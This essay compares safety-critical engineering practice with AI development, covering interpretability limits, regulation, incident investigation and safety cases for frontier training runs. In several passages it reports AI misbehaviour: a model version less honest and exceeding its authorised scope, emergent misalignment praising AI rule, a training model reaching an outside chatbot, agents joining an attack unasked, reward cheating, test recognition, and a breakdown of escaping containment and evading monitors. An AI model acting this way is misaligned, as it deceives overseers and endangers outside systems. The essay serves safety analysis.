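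In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked 30 people working in industry how they manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers then introduced them to STPA and to an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists each part of a system and the ways it could fail. The team often rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, multiplies the three ratings (9, 3 and 8 give 216), and deals with the highest scores first.

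The interviews suggested that both methods could bring structure to disjointed, inconsistent work but would be hard to fit into the fast pace of the machine learning industry. These were first reactions from people who had not yet tried the methods on their own products, so they don't show whether the methods work. The older method is also harder to apply to learned models. It lists each way a part can fail in its own row, so a pump gets separate rows for leaking, sticking and losing pressure. For a neural network, the team may have little to write except "gives a wrong answer".

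### Requirements that nobody can write

Developers of the most critical flight software have to link every piece of code to a written requirement. They test each requirement and measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a requirement is missing, a test is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. Developers use this check to find functions that nobody asked for.

A developer who wants a network to recognise runways can write the requirement "detect any runway within 5 kilometres", but she can't define a runway in terms of pixels. If she could, she might not need a learned model. No weight in the network corresponds to the requirement. In conventional software, measuring which code the tests run exposes unwanted code. The same measurement would reveal nothing about unwanted behaviour in a network, because running all the tests would use nearly every weight.

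She can instead trace the requirement to the data. If the system has to work in fog, at night and on wet concrete, she can check that the training and test images include these conditions. This is a reasonable but incomplete substitute. Ten conditions with five possible values each give nearly 10 million combinations, and the dangerous one may involve a condition nobody listed. Adler and Klaes make a similar point about mobile robots in open work yards. If engineers don't know that a certain kind of vehicle drives there, the robot's manoeuvre for avoiding it may be wrong even though the robot does what they specified.

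An engineer can simplify code by deleting what it doesn't need, but doing the same to a neural network doesn't make it simple enough to inspect. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Song Han and colleagues cut an image network from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. The smaller network needs less memory, but it still has far too many weights to read.

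A developer can still write requirements for what a system must never do. "The agent never orders more than one blood test an hour" is easy to state, test and enforce. Adler and Klaes point out that such requirements can make a system safer but less useful, as a permanent limit on a robot arm's speed and force does. Slowing the arm only when a person is close would avoid most of that loss, but engineers then have to show that the system can recognise a person.

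### Can parts explain the whole?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) object to trying to understand AI from its parts. They compare large networks to the brain and the weather, whose behaviour emerges from a huge number of interactions, and meteorologists don't forecast rain by following molecules. They doubt that anyone can compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also point to a decade of research with few practical results. In March 2025, for example, a team at Google DeepMind gave lower priority to one popular method of extracting features after it did worse than simple classifiers at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study and adjust patterns across the whole network, such as one that corresponds to honesty.

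If they are right, inspecting a model's parts will never give the kind of assurance that inspecting an interlock gives. But researchers can record every number in a network, change one, and run it again from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with the weather. OpenAI's researchers used this control to find how a small model counted brackets, and they correctly predicted which lists would mislead it. The task was very easy and the model very small, so this is weak evidence about frontier models, but it does show that explaining a neural network by its parts can work at least sometimes.

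Safety margins let engineers build safely without explaining everything, but they don't provide the same assurance for neural networks. Aircraft designers can't calculate the path of every swirl of turbulent air, so they build in a margin. American rules require an airliner's structure to carry 1.5 times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. This works because stress on a wing normally rises steadily with the load, so a wing that holds at 1.5 times the expected load will also hold at 1.2 times. With a neural network, a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can change the label the network gives it, so passing a difficult test doesn't guarantee passing an easier one.

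Dividing the system into stages helps engineers even if each stage is opaque, but testing the stages doesn't test how they interact. A consultant on underwater vehicles told Bosch and colleagues about a customer who wanted a vehicle to operate at the press of a button, which meant splitting the task into 250 testable parts. Those parts form 31,125 pairs. Engineers can leave most pairs untested if they know which parts exchange information. They can learn this from a fixed design, but not from an agent that chooses its own tools.

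Adler and Klaes propose stating the assumptions behind each component's test. For example, an infrared camera may detect every worker as long as their clothes don't hide their body heat. The supplier states this condition, and the factory either makes sure it holds or restricts what people wear in that area. The approach suits a camera with one job, but nobody could write a complete list of conditions for a language model that thousands of companies use for different tasks.

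### When a small change has large effects

Reusing a proven design was risky even before AI. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The new rocket built up horizontal speed faster, so one number became too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The main and backup computers ran the same software, so both shut down.

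AI developers often reuse designs, because one base model can become many products. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back, shows how little of a safety record may carry over from one version to the next. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorised scope and less honest about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for later versions, and its engineers can keep it, but they need new evidence about each version's behaviour.

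A fault can also spread to other models, because developers use one model to write training data for another or to grade its answers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI now recommends tracking every such use, so that staff can undo the effects if the first model turns out to be misaligned. Carmakers similarly record which cars contain a faulty part.

Reviewing small changes is even harder. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers, such as praising the idea of AI ruling over people, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming. This didn't happen when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. A reviewer who read the original data might have predicted more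 bad code, but hardly anyone would have predicted harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Ordinary code is easier to read, but agents can write it faster than people can review it. Dykstra notes that an agent can produce a patch before anyone has examined the assumptions behind it, and may also write the tests and explanation that the reviewer relies on. A company can slow the agent to match its reviewers, but it then loses some of the speed it was paying for.

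### Who investigates when an AI system fails?

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates whether the airline agrees or not. The board has no power to regulate airlines, so it isn't judging its own rules. Since 1976, pilots have also reported their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection against penalties. These arrangements rest on assumptions about people and institutions, and nothing about neural networks prevents AI developers from adopting them.

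AI investigators have some advantages over air crash investigators, who cannot rerun a crashed flight. If a company has saved the model and its records, investigators can run the model again from the moment before an incident, hundreds of times, changing one instruction each time.

Developers already learn from their own failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that had been through the company's pre-deployment tests but still failed in new ways when staff used it. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. Before restoring limited access, it also began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. The new tests will catch the same failures if they recur, but a later model may fail differently.

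Outsiders have much less opportunity to learn. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says that outside investigations are voluntary and that the companies largely decide what investigators can see. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, is now looking into Anthropic's incidents. It proposes reading transcripts, interviewing staff and studying the training that may have encouraged the behaviour. Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

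Companies also have to decide what counts as an incident. thezvi would count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. Pilots report near misses for the same reason: the next one may cause harm. With AI agents, though, the investigator may need to read the chain of thought to know there was an attempt.

### What regulators require

Regulators in several industries have had to decide which of these lessons to apply to AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a 2024 concept paper and proposed formal specifications in November 2025. Its approach covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA doesn't accept models that keep learning in service. Applicants must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that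 the data represent those conditions, and give pilots and engineers explanations suited to their jobs.

EASA's paper also asks applicants for a numerical bound on how much worse a model may do on new data than in training. This could limit complexity indirectly. In a textbook version of the bound, a training procedure chooses among N possible models after seeing n independent examples. With 95% confidence,

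true error ≤ training error + √( (ln N + ln 20) / 2n ).

If each of the six questions in the hospital's point score can be worth 0 to 10 points and the threshold can be anything from 0 to 60, there are about 108 million possible scores. The hospital then needs about 107,000 patients to keep the last term below one percentage point. A network with a million 16-bit weights would need about 55 billion. But if the developers test the finished model on new examples, N is 1, and about 15,000 examples are enough for either design. Simple models therefore have an advantage under this bound only when developers rely on training data alone.

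In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a nonbinding roadmap for AI. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning, and proposes introducing AI gradually, starting with low-risk uses. For road vehicles, the specification ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, describes how to derive safety requirements for an AI component, manage its data, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires it.

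The nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, in September 2024. They advise designers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without human approval. They also want the rest of the plant to limit the effects of a failure, as the backup at Sizewell B does.

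Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those for emergency patient triage, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Developers must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

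| Text | Limits complexity? | Requires explanation? | Limits use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper and proposal | Only indirectly | Yes, suited to each group of users | Yes, to assistance and teamwork, with no learning in service |
| FAA roadmap | No | Not as a condition | Proposes starting with low-risk uses |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Can serve as evidence | Yes, to the conditions that the safety argument covers |
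| Nuclear regulators' paper | No fixed limit | Not as a condition | Advises limits based on consequences and autonomy |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | No | Enough to interpret the output | Not directly, but the developer must state the intended purpose |

None of these texts limits a model's size or requires it to be readable. Regulators have mostly responded to opaque systems by restricting where people may use them and asking for more evidence. This is sensible where the use is narrow, because a device that only reads runway signs, for example, has few ways to do harm. Frontier models, however, are sold for almost any task that involves a computer.

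In December 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, suggested common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its capabilities went far beyond what people can understand. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed each capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability.

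OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

### Safety cases for training

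Adler and Klaes's alternative to tables of methods is the assurance case. A safety case is an assurance case about safety, and it requires developers to write down the argument that a standard leaves unstated. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that other safety-critical industries have long used such cases. Each case has a main claim, supporting claims, evidence for each, and the assumptions the reasoning depends on, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the weakest step.

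*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI took this up in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models in training had reached an outside chatbot. The company says it should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It says it is still working towards full safety cases.

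The guidelines cover safeguards, management and the investigation of incidents. Developers should check the training data for tasks that reward cheating, and adjust the graders to penalise models that exploit flaws in a test. The Indian Express reports that a run should stop if the model recognises tests too often. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto a run. According to IT之家, the managers responsible would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

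A simple calculation shows what the evidence has to establish. For a training run to harm outsiders, the model has to attempt something harmful, get past the containment, and escape the monitors for long enough. The chance of harm is therefore

P(attempt) × P(escape, given an attempt) × P(not stopped in time, given an escape).

If each of these three probabilities were 1 in 10 (an invented figure), the chance of all three events happening would be 1 in 1,000 per run. But a model clever enough to escape is probably also better than average at evading monitors. If its chance of evading them is 1 in 2, the overall chance rises to 1 in 200. A safety case therefore needs evidence for each probability given that the earlier steps have already happened.

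The best evidence is about containment, because testers can attack it directly, as OpenAI does using its own models as attackers. These tests find weaknesses, but a model still in training may become a better attacker than the models used in the tests. For monitoring, OpenAI has the replay of the July attack and the September incident, which are too few cases to establish a failure rate.

The chance of an attempt is the hardest to estimate. Models often recognise tests, and hundreds of agents joined the July attack without being asked. Current evidence can therefore support a case that a particular run is well contained, but not a claim that the model would be safe without containment.

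The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. Once employees start using a model, it can reach more of the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A safety case based on isolation then no longer holds, and OpenAI has to make a new one that depends more on the model's behaviour. Dykstra recommends measuring how quickly an organisation withdraws a claim after an assumption behind it fails. A lab that changes its models every few weeks would need to withdraw such claims very quickly.

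A safety case also needs a limit that the risk must be shown to stay under. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, complains that OpenAI treats training as something that has to happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a company should train this way only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. thezvi would accept some expected damage if it stays well within what OpenAI can pay and the company does pay, but he sees potentially catastrophic damage as a very different situation. He praises the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, partly because they list particular risks and so can't cover those nobody thought of.

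Outsiders are starting to examine some of the supporting claims. Apollo Research will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers, whether difficult tests bring out such behaviour, and whether models have tried it during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and will see some safety case documents, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, although an outsider could do that without understanding the model.
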